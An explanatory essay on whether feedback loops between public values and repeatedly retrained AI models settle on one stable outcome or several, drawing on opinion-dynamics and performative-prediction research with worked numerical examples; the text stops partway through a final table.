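# When feedback between human values and AI models has one stable outcome or several

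## How values can circulate between people and AI models

AI models learn part of their behaviour from what people say they prefer. A developer shows people several answers to the same request, records which ones they like best, and trains the model to give more answers like those. People then use the model for advice or help with writing, and some of their values may shift as they do. The developer then gathers preferences for the next model from a public that the last model has already influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe this as a feedback loop and ask what equilibrium it will reach. They use the term lock-in for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. A society might reach the same state from any starting point, or it might reach one of several, depending on which view led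 early on. These are different problems and need different remedies.

Company publications give a partial view of how preferences reach AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank candidate responses to prompts where the right behaviour is open to dispute. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed about 80% of the time with how a model applied the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and set others aside. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study that found six leading US companies feeding user inputs back into their models.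 None of this shows how much a shift in public opinion changes the next model. Much of the conversation data presumably teaches models to follow instructions or write better code, and has little to do with values.

Experiments provide evidence that values can also pass from models to people. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss morally dubious acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The judgments moved in the intended direction and the change was still present two weeks later, while neutral conversations had no effect. Most assistants have no such instructions, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to ordinary use. In their study, 200 US adults either talked through a dilemma with a chatbot that was not allowed to recommend anything,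 or read fixed AI-written text. The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Such shifts matter to the feedback loop only to the extent that they remain when the developer next collects training data, so a change that fades within one sitting adds little unless frequent use keeps renewing it.

### The loop as a map

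Two values, A and B, can conflict, as frankness and tact sometimes do. The *public share*, x, is the fraction of people who favour A over B. The *model lean*, m, is the probability that a model's output favours A over B. If A is frankness, B is tact, x = 0.6 and m = 0.7, then six in ten people favour frankness over tact, as do seven in ten of the model's outputs. With three values, the public share becomes a list, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

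Two rules connect these numbers. The *retraining response* turns the public share into the next model's lean, m = R(x). The *uptake response* turns the model's lean into the next public share, x' = U(m), where the prime marks the following round; it may also depend on what people already think. Putting the two together gives a single map from one round's share to the next:

x' = F(x)

The map leaves out much, including irregular model releases, competition between developers, and the direct influence people have on one another. But it is enough to show how the outcomes arise.

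A *fixed point* is a share that one full round leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x. If F is drawn as a curve inside a square, with this round's share along the bottom and the next round's up the side, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell an argument that economists made in the 1950s about public forecasts. An unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to touch the diagonal, so any continuous loop has at least one fixed point. The argument does not show how many there are or whether the loop would ever reach one.

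A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge. A fixed point to which the loop returns in this way is an *attractor*, and the set of starting points from which the loop reaches it is its *basin*. A marble balanced on top of a hill is also at a fixed point, but the smallest nudge sends it away for good. On a level table, a marble stays wherever someone puts it. This is the *neutral case*, in which the loop has a continuous range of fixed points and none of them pulls the state towards it.

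The *loop gain* distinguishes these situations. It is the slope of F, the factor by which a small change in the public share is multiplied after one full round. Suppose one extra percentage point of public support adds 0.8 of a point to the model's lean, and each point of lean adds 0.3 of a point to the next public share. The gain is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so a disturbance loses about three quarters of its size every round. A fixed point with a gain between −1 and 1 is an attractor (a negative gain means that the share overshoots and swings from side to side). If the gain is above 1, disturbances grow. Qiu and colleagues similarly distinguish self-diminishing from self-amplifying loops. In their model, the loop amplifies when the number of users, multiplied by how much the AI trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the AI, exceeds 1. However, it amplifies the weight that a belief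 carries, not the share of people who hold it.

A *contraction* is a loop that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion each round. It has exactly one attractor, because a second fixed point would have to move closer to the first, and fixed points do not move. An *anchor* is an influence on the public or the model that the loop does not change, such as a religious upbringing or an archive of text from before the first chatbot.

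### Three short runs

The numbers below are invented, and the calculations are illustrations rather than estimates.

Start with averaging that has an anchor on each side. People give a weight of 0.7 to a tradition under which 60% would favour A, and a weight of 0.3 to the model. The developer gives a weight of 0.2 to a fixed, evenly balanced data set and 0.8 to current public opinion:

x' = 0.7·0.6 + 0.3·m

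m = 0.2·0.5 + 0.8·x

Substituting the second line into the first gives x' = 0.45 + 0.24x. The share stops changing when x = 0.45 + 0.24x, so x = 0.45/0.76, or about 0.592. Publics that start at 0.1 and 0.9 both converge to this value. The gap between them is initially 0.8, then 0.192 after one round and less than 0.001 after five. The loop is a contraction with a gain of 0.24 everywhere. The final share is a weighted average of the two anchors, with about 92% of the weight on the tradition, 8% on the balanced data and none on the starting share.

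Now keep the averaging and take away the anchors. People give 0.7 to whatever they currently think, in place of the tradition, and the developer trains on current opinion alone:

x' = 0.7·x + 0.3·m

m = x

The result is x' = x, so every share is a fixed point and the gain is exactly 1. This is the neutral case. If a scandal or a popular film moves the public from 0.40 to 0.45, the share stays at 0.45 until something else moves it. In a finite population, chance alone can move the share. In the voter model, each person copies one randomly chosen neighbour, and chance eventually carries one view to unanimity. A view's probability of winning equals its starting share, as *Best-of-Three Voting on Dense Graphs* (2019) notes, so a view with 40% support has a 40% chance of winning.

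A small change in the copying rule produces the third kind of behaviour. Suppose that for each output the model samples three opinions from the public and sides with the majority, and that people then adopt the model's lean outright. The chance that at least two of the three opinions favour A is x³ + 3x²(1 − x), which simplifies to

x' = 3x² − 2x³

In the square, this map is an S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, ½ and 1. Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, derives the same map for people who meet in random groups of three and all adopt the group's majority view. The slope at ½ is 3/2, so a lead of one percentage point grows to one and a half. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so disturbances die out quickly. Both points are therefore attractors, and ½ is the boundary between their basins.

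| Round | Anchored, from 0.1 | Anchored, from 0.9 | S-shaped, from 0.4 | S-shaped, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.666 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.593 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

The anchored publics began 80 points apart and finished together, while the S-shaped ones began only 20 points apart and finished at opposite ends. *Sociophysics*, an earlier review (Galam, 2008), applies the map to a hierarchy in which groups of three elect representatives, who then form groups of three to elect the next level. A party with 43% support at the bottom has none seven levels up. A loop can also switch between having one attractor and two as a setting changes over time. The mathematics of nonlinear responses covers such switches (bifurcations)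 and the failure to switch back afterwards (hysteresis).

Averaging leads to one outcome in the anchored run but not in the unanchored run, although both use the same weights on people's side. The idea that averaging always leads to one outcome may come partly from a well-known result in Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on. In that model, everyone repeatedly moves to a weighted average of their neighbours' views, and a connected group ends in full agreement. But the view they agree on is an average of their starting views, so a group with different starting views would agree just as fully on something else.

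Any anchor, however weak, is enough to give a single stable outcome, but in practice a very weak one hardly differs from none. If the anchor at 0.6 has a weight of only 0.01 and the current share has a weight of 0.99, then x' = 0.006 + 0.99x. The distance to 0.6 then takes about 69 rounds to halve, or about 69 years with one new model a year.

### What becomes of an early default

A default is what a model does when nobody has asked for anything else, and OpenAI cites the power of defaults as a reason for consulting the public about them. Suppose an early model's default lowers public support for A by four percentage points, once, and later models drop that default. In the anchored loop, the effect is less than a tenth of a point after three rounds. In the neutral loop, support stays four points lower indefinitely. In the S-shaped loop, the effect depends on how much support A had before.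 If the default lowers support from 52% to 48%, support keeps falling towards 0, whereas without the default it would have passed 99% within ten rounds. If the default lowers support from 80% to 76%, A still wins, but slightly later.

If the feedback has one stable outcome, a developer can correct a poor default after release, because the loop gradually removes the default's effect. If it has several, that correction may come too late, so any debate about the default should happen before release. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, produced both patterns with an image generator that they retrained for 20 rounds on pictures chosen by a simulated user. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% when the user initially preferred them, and cats took over when the user initially preferred cats. When 90% of each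 training batch came from a fixed set of real photographs, the mix of images stayed close to even from both starting preferences. The user's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the takeovers resulted more from the initial preferences than from any change in them.

A single attractor is not necessarily a good one. Suppose that, in the anchored run, people instead give a weight of 0.2 to their tradition (still 60% for A) and 0.8 to the model, while the developer gives half the weight to a fixed data set in which only 10% of the material favours A. The map becomes x' = 0.16 + 0.4x, and every starting point leads to about 0.27, less than half the 0.6 support that A would have had from the tradition alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out more generally that a predictive model can be the best possible fit to the data its own deployment generates even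 though another model would do better once deployed. They compare such stable points to echo chambers.

Tomašev and colleagues work out a case in which the single outcome gets worse as the AI's influence grows. A user adapts to changing circumstances while a personal assistant pulls them towards a running average of their past values. If circumstances drift at a steady rate, the user ends up a constant distance behind, whatever their starting point. With the paper's default settings, the formula for a single user gives a lag of 40 time steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. In the paper's model, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them. When circumstances changed suddenly in a simulation, the users under the strongest pull stayed badly out of step with them and kept relying on the assistant throughout.

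## Mathematical results on averaging between people and a model

The short runs above treated the public as a single number, but people also listen to one another, and some rely on AI models far more than others do. Researchers have long studied how opinions change when members of a network keep averaging them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) covers four models of this process from the 1950s to the 1990s, two of which are the starting point for recent work on AI and public opinion.

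### People who average with one another

In the DeGroot model from the introduction, person i's next opinion, a number between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of the current ones:

xᵢ' = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the attention that person i pays to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, perhaps through intermediaries, the group reaches the full agreement described earlier, unless the network cycles. (Two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright will swap views for ever.)

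Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.9 to her own opinion and 0.1 to Ben's, while Ben gives 0.7 to his own and 0.3 to Ann's. Ben moves three times as far towards Ann as she moves towards him, so they meet three quarters of the way from his starting point to hers. If Ann starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.4, they end at 0.7. If Ann starts at 0.2 instead, they end at 0.25. The starting opinions therefore determine a unique consensus, and different starting opinions can lead to a different one. If a news story later shifts them both from 0.7 to 0.75, they stay at 0.75. For this reason, *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) describes the DeGroot model, which is a neutral case with many people, as never stable even though it converges.

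The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a fixed opinion uᵢ to which each person keeps returning:

xᵢ' = sᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ + (1 − sᵢ)·uᵢ

Here sᵢ is the person's susceptibility to others, and setting it to 1 for everyone gives the DeGroot model again. If Ann and Ben keep their old weights but each give half of their attention to fixed opinions of 0.8 and 0.4, they settle at about 0.77 and 0.49. They settle there whatever they currently think, because the current opinions drop out of the solution:

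x = (I − SW)⁻¹(I − S)u

W is the table of attention weights, S holds the susceptibilities and I is the identity matrix. Only u, the list of fixed opinions, contains information about what people favour.

Agreement among people is different from independence from the starting point. If Ann and Ben are each drawn back to a fixed opinion of their own, their starting opinions don't affect where either of them ends up, but they still disagree with each other.

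In the original version of the model, each person's fixed opinion is the one they held at the start, so history matters only through these anchors. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, show that such a network is equivalent to one in which people follow a set of leaders whose opinions never change. According to *Novel Multidimensional Models*, a Friedkin–Johnsen network is unstable only if it contains a subgroup that follows the DeGroot rule and ignores everybody else. One anchored person is therefore enough to determine the outcome, provided that everyone else listens to them, directly or through others.

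### A model that trains on its users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI model to the DeGroot network. Their subject is factual belief. Each person starts with one noisy, unbiased estimate of an unknown quantity, and no further evidence arrives. The AI's output, a, and each person's belief, pᵢ, then change as follows:

a' = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·Σᵢ αᵢ·pᵢ

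pᵢ' = (1 − βᵢ)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·pⱼ + βᵢ·a

The training weight αᵢ is the share of the training data that reflects person i, and these weights add up to 1. The reliance βᵢ is the weight person i gives to the AI. The refresh parameter ρ is the weight the AI gives to its own past output, so the AI updates slowly when ρ is high.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone, including the AI, converges on one consensus under mild conditions: the AI updates at least a little, nobody relies on it completely, and somebody uses it. The proof treats the AI as one more member of a DeGroot network, so the consensus is again a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and the AI changes how much weight each person's starting belief gets.

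An example with two people and invented numbers shows how. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and the other's, so without an AI each would have a weight of 0.5 in the consensus. The AI has training weights of 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, perhaps because the first writes four times as much online. Both people give the AI a weight of 0.4, and the refresh parameter is 0.5. The first person's opinion starts at 1 and the second's at 0, so the final consensus equals the first person's weight.

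After one round of conversation both people hold 0.5. The AI has learned from their starting opinions and stands at 0.8. From then on the two people are identical, and only two numbers change:

p' = 0.6p + 0.4a

a' = 0.5a + 0.5p

| Round | Both people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Limit | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The quantity 5p + 4a is the same in every round, so the limit is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8)/9, or 0.633. The first person's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.633. If the two people swap their starting opinions, the consensus is 0.367. All of the effect comes from the AI's first training set, because once the two people hold the same opinion, it makes no difference whose words the AI learns from.

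The paper's measure of success is the learning gap, the distance between the consensus and the plain average of everyone's starting estimates. That average is the best available answer when all the estimates are equally good. In the example, the gap is zero without the AI and 0.133 with it. A dispute over values has no correct answer, but the gap still shows how unequally the consensus weights people's starting views.

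#### How fast the AI updates

The main theorem concerns a society with a majority and a minority, whose members talk mostly within their own group. Members of the larger group have more contacts, so the majority has too much influence even without the AI. A majority twice the size of the minority makes up two thirds of the population, but its weight in the consensus rises towards four fifths as the groups become more segregated. Well-chosen training weights could correct this, but a developer will not know exactly how segregated the society is, or who relies on the AI and how heavily.

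Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation within a given range and under every pattern of reliance. They find that a range of weights does this if the AI updates more slowly than a critical speed. Above that speed, essentially no weights do, because the AI copies current opinion, including distortions caused by segregation, and feeds it back to the public.

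Under the theorem, slow updating can still do harm. In the two-person case, raising the refresh parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the first person's weight to 0.74, because the lopsided first training set influences the model for longer. Slow updating gives a developer the chance to choose good training weights, but it also makes bad ones more harmful. The critical speed does not affect the number of outcomes. Whether updating is faster or slower than that speed, the society reaches one consensus, which depends on the starting opinions.

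When the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving it more than 0.8 of the training weight always makes the learning gap worse, and the harm grows as segregation rises. Favouring the minority can help, but the paper finds that when people rely on the AI only lightly, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. When segregation is low, favouring the minority overcorrects, and when segregation is high, the two groups have too little contact to limit the AI's tilt.

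#### One AI or several

The paper also compares a single global AI with local ones, in a setting with two topics where each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local AI learns about a topic from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. These local AIs reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI that has a single set of training weights widens the gap on at least one topic, because the weights that suit one topic are wrong for the other.

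This result assumes we know which group is informed. That may be reasonable for local health services or a regional labour market, but it is much harder to say which group has first-hand knowledge of whether frankness matters more than tact. The case for local AIs therefore applies only in part to values. Local AIs might preserve differences between communities, but the theorem is about accuracy.

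### Consensus through accurate prediction

Unlike the people in that model, those in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) are each anchored by an innate opinion that never changes. A platform gives each person a prediction of their own opinion, and the person mixes it with their innate opinion, giving the prediction a weight of β. People then influence one another under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The platform observes the opinions they express and uses them as its next predictions. In the basic version, the platform predicts perfectly and is not designed to persuade anyone.

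Two people are enough to see what this does. Suppose their innate opinions are 0.9 and 0.1, and that a conversation halves whatever gap they bring to it. If g is the gap between the opinions they express, then

g' = 0.5·[(1 − β)·0.8 + β·g]

Without the platform, β is 0 and the gap stays at 0.4. The gap settles at about 0.27 if β is 0.5, 0.07 if β is 0.9, and less than 0.01 if β is 0.99. The midpoint remains 0.5 throughout. Each prediction carries the result of the last conversation into the next one, which narrows the gap further. The innate opinions reopen some of the gap each time, but they reopen less of it when people pay more attention to the platform.

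Wu and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one equilibrium if at least one person is not completely open to peer influence. In networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibilities, raising β makes opinions less varied but doesn't change their average. In any connected network where people are partly but not completely open to their peers, the population approaches consensus as β approaches 1, even though peer influence alone would leave it in disagreement.

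As β approaches 1, convergence slows, and full consensus appears only in the limit. At exactly β = 1, innate opinions have no influence, and the consensus depends on the platform's first predictions. At any lower value, the platform makes people more alike, but the outcome does not depend on early events. Homogeneity alone is therefore poor evidence that a loop could have reached a different outcome.

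The paper's appendix also works out whose opinions determine the consensus when people have no resistance to their peers. If everyone is equally influential in the network, a person's innate opinion counts in proportion to 1 − β, where β is the weight that person gives the platform. Someone who gives the platform a weight of 0.2 therefore counts four times as much as someone who gives it 0.8.

A platform can also connect people who never meet. In ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), Abebe and Mendler-Dünner give the example of someone who looks at five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five the next day probably gets a recommendation for that laptop. In the full paper, the platform can observe only some people and predicts the average of their opinions for everyone else. A person who ignores all their friends but not the platform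 still absorbs their friends' views.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory in a less tidy setting by running simulations on a network of 2,163 users of Pokec, an online social network, with initial opinions about smoking taken from their profiles. The variation in opinion fell almost to zero within 30 rounds of retraining under all four prediction methods. When a small neural network made the predictions, however, the opinion of a user the researchers tracked sometimes did not settle. The network and initial opinions came from real data, but the researchers drew the weight each person gives the platform at random, with an average of about 0.9.

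### When the gain passes 1

Averaging alone cannot raise the loop gain above 1, because the weights add up to 1. Two other papers allow influence to add up to more than 1. In a linear loop, x' = c + g·x, a gain g above 1 makes the distance from the fixed point grow without limit. The loop has no second fixed point to move to, because a straight line can cross the diagonal x' = x only once.

Qiu and colleagues study N − 1 people and one AI who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. At every step each person makes a new noisy measurement and combines it with what the AI reports. The AI, in turn, combines what the people report. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's view already contains its own, so they count the same evidence again and again. With λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI, the threshold mentioned in the introduction is

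(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ = 1

With 100 people and an AI, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. Larger groups do not necessarily cross it because, according to the paper, people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group.

Everyone's estimate converges to the truth if the product is below the threshold, but does so with probability zero if it is above. If the product is 1.1, the evidence in circulation gains 10% in weight on each trip from the people to the AI and back. After 50 trips, the first measurements carry about 117 times their original weight, while a new measurement counts once. Confidence grows exponentially and the estimate stops moving. Qiu and colleagues simulated these equations 15 times each with the product at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The estimates approached the truth at 0.9 and also at 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0. At 1.1, each run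 settled on its own false value.

"False" here means only that the final estimate differs from the truth. The theorem shows that this almost certainly happens, but it doesn't give the size of the error, and a run with lucky early measurements could end very close to the truth. The possible end points form a continuous range. Slightly different measurements at the start lead to a slightly different final belief, and no value attracts nearby runs. In that respect the model resembles the neutral case, except that the public becomes harder to move over time.

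In Bos and Bosi (2026), *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, it is error itself that grows. The paper follows the average distortion of people's beliefs, E, and the distortion of the AI's output, q, both of which measure distance from the truth:

E' = (1 − δ)·[(1 − μ)·s·E + μ·(1 − κ)·q]

q' = γ·q + (1 − γ)·E

People take a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Sharing between people multiplies distortion by s (the paper writes this factor as α), and checking removes a fraction δ of it. A regulator can filter out a fraction κ of the AI's distortion before it spreads. The AI gives a weight of γ to its past and the rest to what society now believes. Distortion dies out if

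(1 − δ)·[(1 − μ)·s + μ·(1 − κ)] < 1

and grows without limit if the left-hand side is above 1.

If sharing multiplies distortion by 1.5, checking removes a tenth, and there is no AI, distortion grows by 35% a round. If people instead get 30% of their information from an unfiltered AI, and γ is 0.5, it grows by about 15% a round. The AI slows the growth because it repeats distortions without multiplying them. With a perfectly accurate AI, only 94.5% of the distortion would survive each round, so it would eventually disappear. If checking is enough to contain the distortion people share among themselves, the equations are stable with any amount of AI, even without a filter. The equations therefore support the conclusion that retraining can sustain runaway distortion that an accurate AI would have ended, but cannot start it in a society that was stable without AI. This is a more limited conclusion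 than Bos and Bosi's presentation of retraining as a source of systemic risk.

#### What limits on opinion would change

Neither model has several separate attractors. Bos and Bosi also say that their linear equations are an approximation that holds near the truth. Unlimited growth in these equations therefore means that beliefs leave that region, and the equations cannot show where they go.

A public share has to stay between 0 and 1, and this limit can turn runaway growth into two stable outcomes. Suppose the loop is x' = 0.5 + 1.2·(x − 0.5), except that the share stops at 0 or 1. A share that starts at 0.52 reaches 1 after 18 rounds, and one that starts at 0.48 reaches 0, so both ends are attractors. More generally, any continuous loop that has a fixed point between 0 and 1 with a gain above 1 has at least two more fixed points. Just to the right of that point, the graph of x' against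 x is above the diagonal x' = x. Because x' cannot exceed 1, the graph must meet the diagonal again at or before x = 1. The same argument gives another fixed point on the left, since x' cannot fall below 0.

Limits on other quantities have different effects. In Bos and Bosi's model, distortion cannot be negative. If it grew until it hit a ceiling, every society that began with some distortion would end at the same high level, a single, bad attractor. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a cap on the weight that people give to the AI would bring their beliefs back to the truth, because people's own measurements would keep accumulating and eventually outweigh the AI. A gain above 1 is therefore a reason to look for several outcomes but does not guarantee them, because the result also depends on what is growing and what stops it.

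### Anchors that move

The anchors discussed so far never change, but people's underlying values do change over a lifetime or between generations, partly because of current opinion. Tian and Wang consider groups that discuss a series of related issues. Each person's fixed opinion on the next issue depends partly on their previous one and partly on other people's. Even stubborn people then reach consensus over the series, as long as the views of at least one partly stubborn person can spread to all the others.

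Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, model a series of discussions in which people's final opinions in one discussion become their anchors for the next. People vote between discussions, and anyone whose opinion is too far from the vote's result refuses to move in the following discussion. In their example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0. Without the vote, the group converges on 1/5, the average of the starting opinions. With the vote, the person at 1 does not move for one discussion while the others move to about 0.64, and the group then converges on 5/7. In both versions the result depends on the starting opinions, because the anchors are updated to match people's opinions instead of staying fixed.

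The same thing can happen between a public and a developer, with one important difference: the developer's anchor may stay where it is. In the anchored run from the introduction, the public settled at 0.592, between a tradition at 0.6 and the developer's balanced data set at 0.5. Now let the tradition, h, move a tenth of the way towards current opinion in every round:

x' = 0.7·h + 0.3·m

m = 0.2·0.5 + 0.8·x

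h' = 0.9·h + 0.1·x

At a fixed point, the third equation requires h = x. The first then requires m = x, and the second holds only if x = 0.5. The public therefore ends at the developer's anchor, wherever its tradition began. This happens even though the tradition has more than three times the weight of the developer's data set at every step, because the tradition changes over time while the data set stays fixed.

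The change would be hard to notice as it happened. Support for A falls from 0.592 to 0.546 after 100 rounds and to 0.523 after 200. If the developer gives the fixed data a weight of only 0.01, the public still ends at 0.5, but the remaining distance to that point takes about 1,850 rounds to halve. Over any realistic period, the loop therefore behaves as if there were no fixed data, which is the neutral case.

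The result also depends on no part of the tradition being permanent. Suppose that in every round people give a weight of 0.01 to the original value of 0.6, perhaps because they still read the old books, 0.09 to current opinion, and 0.9 to the tradition as it stands. The public then settles at 0.554, and the long-run shift falls from about nine percentage points to about four.

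## Mathematical results on repeated retraining

In the averaging models, the AI's output is a weighted average of people's opinions. In practice, however, a developer picks the version of a model that makes the smallest errors on the available data, and that model then changes the data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general mathematical model of this process in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same mathematics applies when the model is a chatbot and the data are people's opinions.

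### The contraction theorem

A model has adjustable settings θ, and D(θ) is the data that people produce once a model with those settings is in use. Retraining replaces θ with the settings that have the lowest average loss, a measure of the model's errors, on D(θ). A model with settings θ is a fixed point of retraining if no other settings have a lower average loss on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

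Their theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the settings move by one unit. The distance between two data sets is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one set into the other. If support for A rises from 50% to 52%, two people in a hundred have to switch, so the distance is 0.02. The strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves: its slope increases by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best settings. The smoothness, L, is the most that this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. (The paper writes it as β, a letter with another meaning below.) The theorem states that retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point if

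ε < γ/L

To see why, take two models whose settings are a distance d apart, and retrain each on the data it generates. Call the new models P and Q. On Q's training data, the average slope of the loss at Q is zero, because Q is the best fit there. P's training data are at most εd away from Q's, so on P's data the slope at Q is at most L·ε·d. But P is the best fit to those data, so strong convexity makes the slope at Q at least γ times the distance between P and Q. Therefore

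distance between P and Q ≤ (εL/γ)·d

If εL/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that some loops converge no faster than this, so a faster rate cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions.

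The condition is simpler when the model has a single setting, its lean m. Suppose each person scores 1 if they favour A and 0 if they favour B, and the loss is half the squared difference between that score and m. The best-fitting lean is then the share of the public that favours A, and both γ and L equal 1. The sensitivity is the steepest slope of the uptake response. The loop therefore has one outcome if that slope is below 1, for example if an extra percentage point of lean never moves the public share by more than 0.9 of a point. This is the loop-gain condition from the introduction, but it must hold at every lean, not only at the fixed point.

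Without strong convexity, weak influence does not guarantee that retraining settles on a single outcome. Suppose the developer minimizes the absolute difference between m and people's scores instead of the squared difference. The best-fitting model always gives the majority's answer, so a swing in the public share from 49% to 51% moves m from 0 to 1. Let the public share be h + 0.1·(m − 0.5), where h is the share under a balanced model. The model can move the public share by at most ten percentage points. Yet if h is between 0.45 and 0.55, whichever answer the model gives first creates a majority for that answer, so the loop has two attractors. Outside that range it has only one. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model swings between extremes forever, however weak its influence.

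### When the theorem gives no guarantee

If the sensitivity is above γ/L, several things can happen. Take the squared loss again, so that the threshold is 1:

- If the public's response follows the S-shaped curve from the introduction, the steepest slope is 1.5 and there are two attractors.
- If the public share is 0.6 for any lean up to 0.1, rises steadily to 0.8 at a lean of 0.2 and then stays there, the steepest slope is 2. The loop still has only one attractor, at 0.8, because the steep part is nowhere near a fixed point.
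- If people react against the model, with a slope of −1.5 around an even split, the share soon alternates between 0 and 1.

The existence argument from the introduction also applies here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists at any sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the settings are bounded. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that for models with many settings, finding even an approximately stable one can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game as soon as the threshold is passed. Computer scientists expect no efficient method for that problem. This worst-case result does not apply to a loop with one number, where repeatedly halving the search interval would find a stable point quickly.

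Reusing old data can help a loop settle. Khorsandi and colleagues train each model on the average of the last two rounds of data. Under somewhat different assumptions, this raises the limit for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. With a gain of −1.1, for example, training on only the latest data produces ever wider swings, while averaging two rounds makes the swings die out. But averaging leaves the set of stable models unchanged, and a fixed point with a gain above 1 still repels the loop, so reusing data this way cannot turn several outcomes into one.

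Competition between developers can make a stable loop unstable. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a matrix of how strongly each model's deployment can move each model's next version, including its own. The matrix's largest growth factor (the spectral radius) replaces εL/γ. A single joint outcome is guaranteed when this factor is below 1, but not in general when it is above 1. Suppose each of two models moves its own next version by 0.5 and the other's by 0.6. Either model would be stable alone, but together they have a growth factor of 1.1.

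The theorem also assumes that the public has no memory. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the same model always produces the same data in the basic framework, whenever the developer deploys it. The unanchored loop from the introduction violates this assumption. A one-point change in the model's lean moves the next public share by only 0.3 of a point, but if the same model stayed in use, the public would eventually adopt its lean in full. The long-run sensitivity is therefore 1, which makes the loop the neutral case even though 0.3 is below the threshold. Short experiments on persuasion could understate the loop gain for the same reason.

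*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) allows the data to depend on the whole history of deployed models. Its stability guarantee applies to a mixture of the models deployed over time and requires no limit on how strongly the data respond to those models. Because the guarantee also covers feedback loops with two attractors, it does not imply a single outcome.

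### A signal that the model cannot move

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) drops the requirement that the model's influence be small and instead assumes that the data contain some component the model does not affect. His example is a video platform, where watch time depends partly on how prominently the platform displays a video and partly on how good the video is.

For values, let f be a score for how strongly the model favours A, with negative scores for B and zero for neutrality. Let f* be the score that people would give if no model influenced them. Once a model with score f is in use, people's average score is αf* + βf, where α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the strength of the model's influence. The developer minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the new score, which discourages strong leanings. Such penalties are known as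 regularization, and developers normally use them to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. Setting the slope of the penalized loss to zero gives

f' = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ). The loop converges from every start if |β| is less than 1 + δ. (With the usual loss for yes-or-no data, the same recursion holds on the log-odds scale.)

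In the following runs, f* is 1, α is 0.1 and the first model leans towards B with a score of −1.

| Round | β = 0.9, no penalty | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
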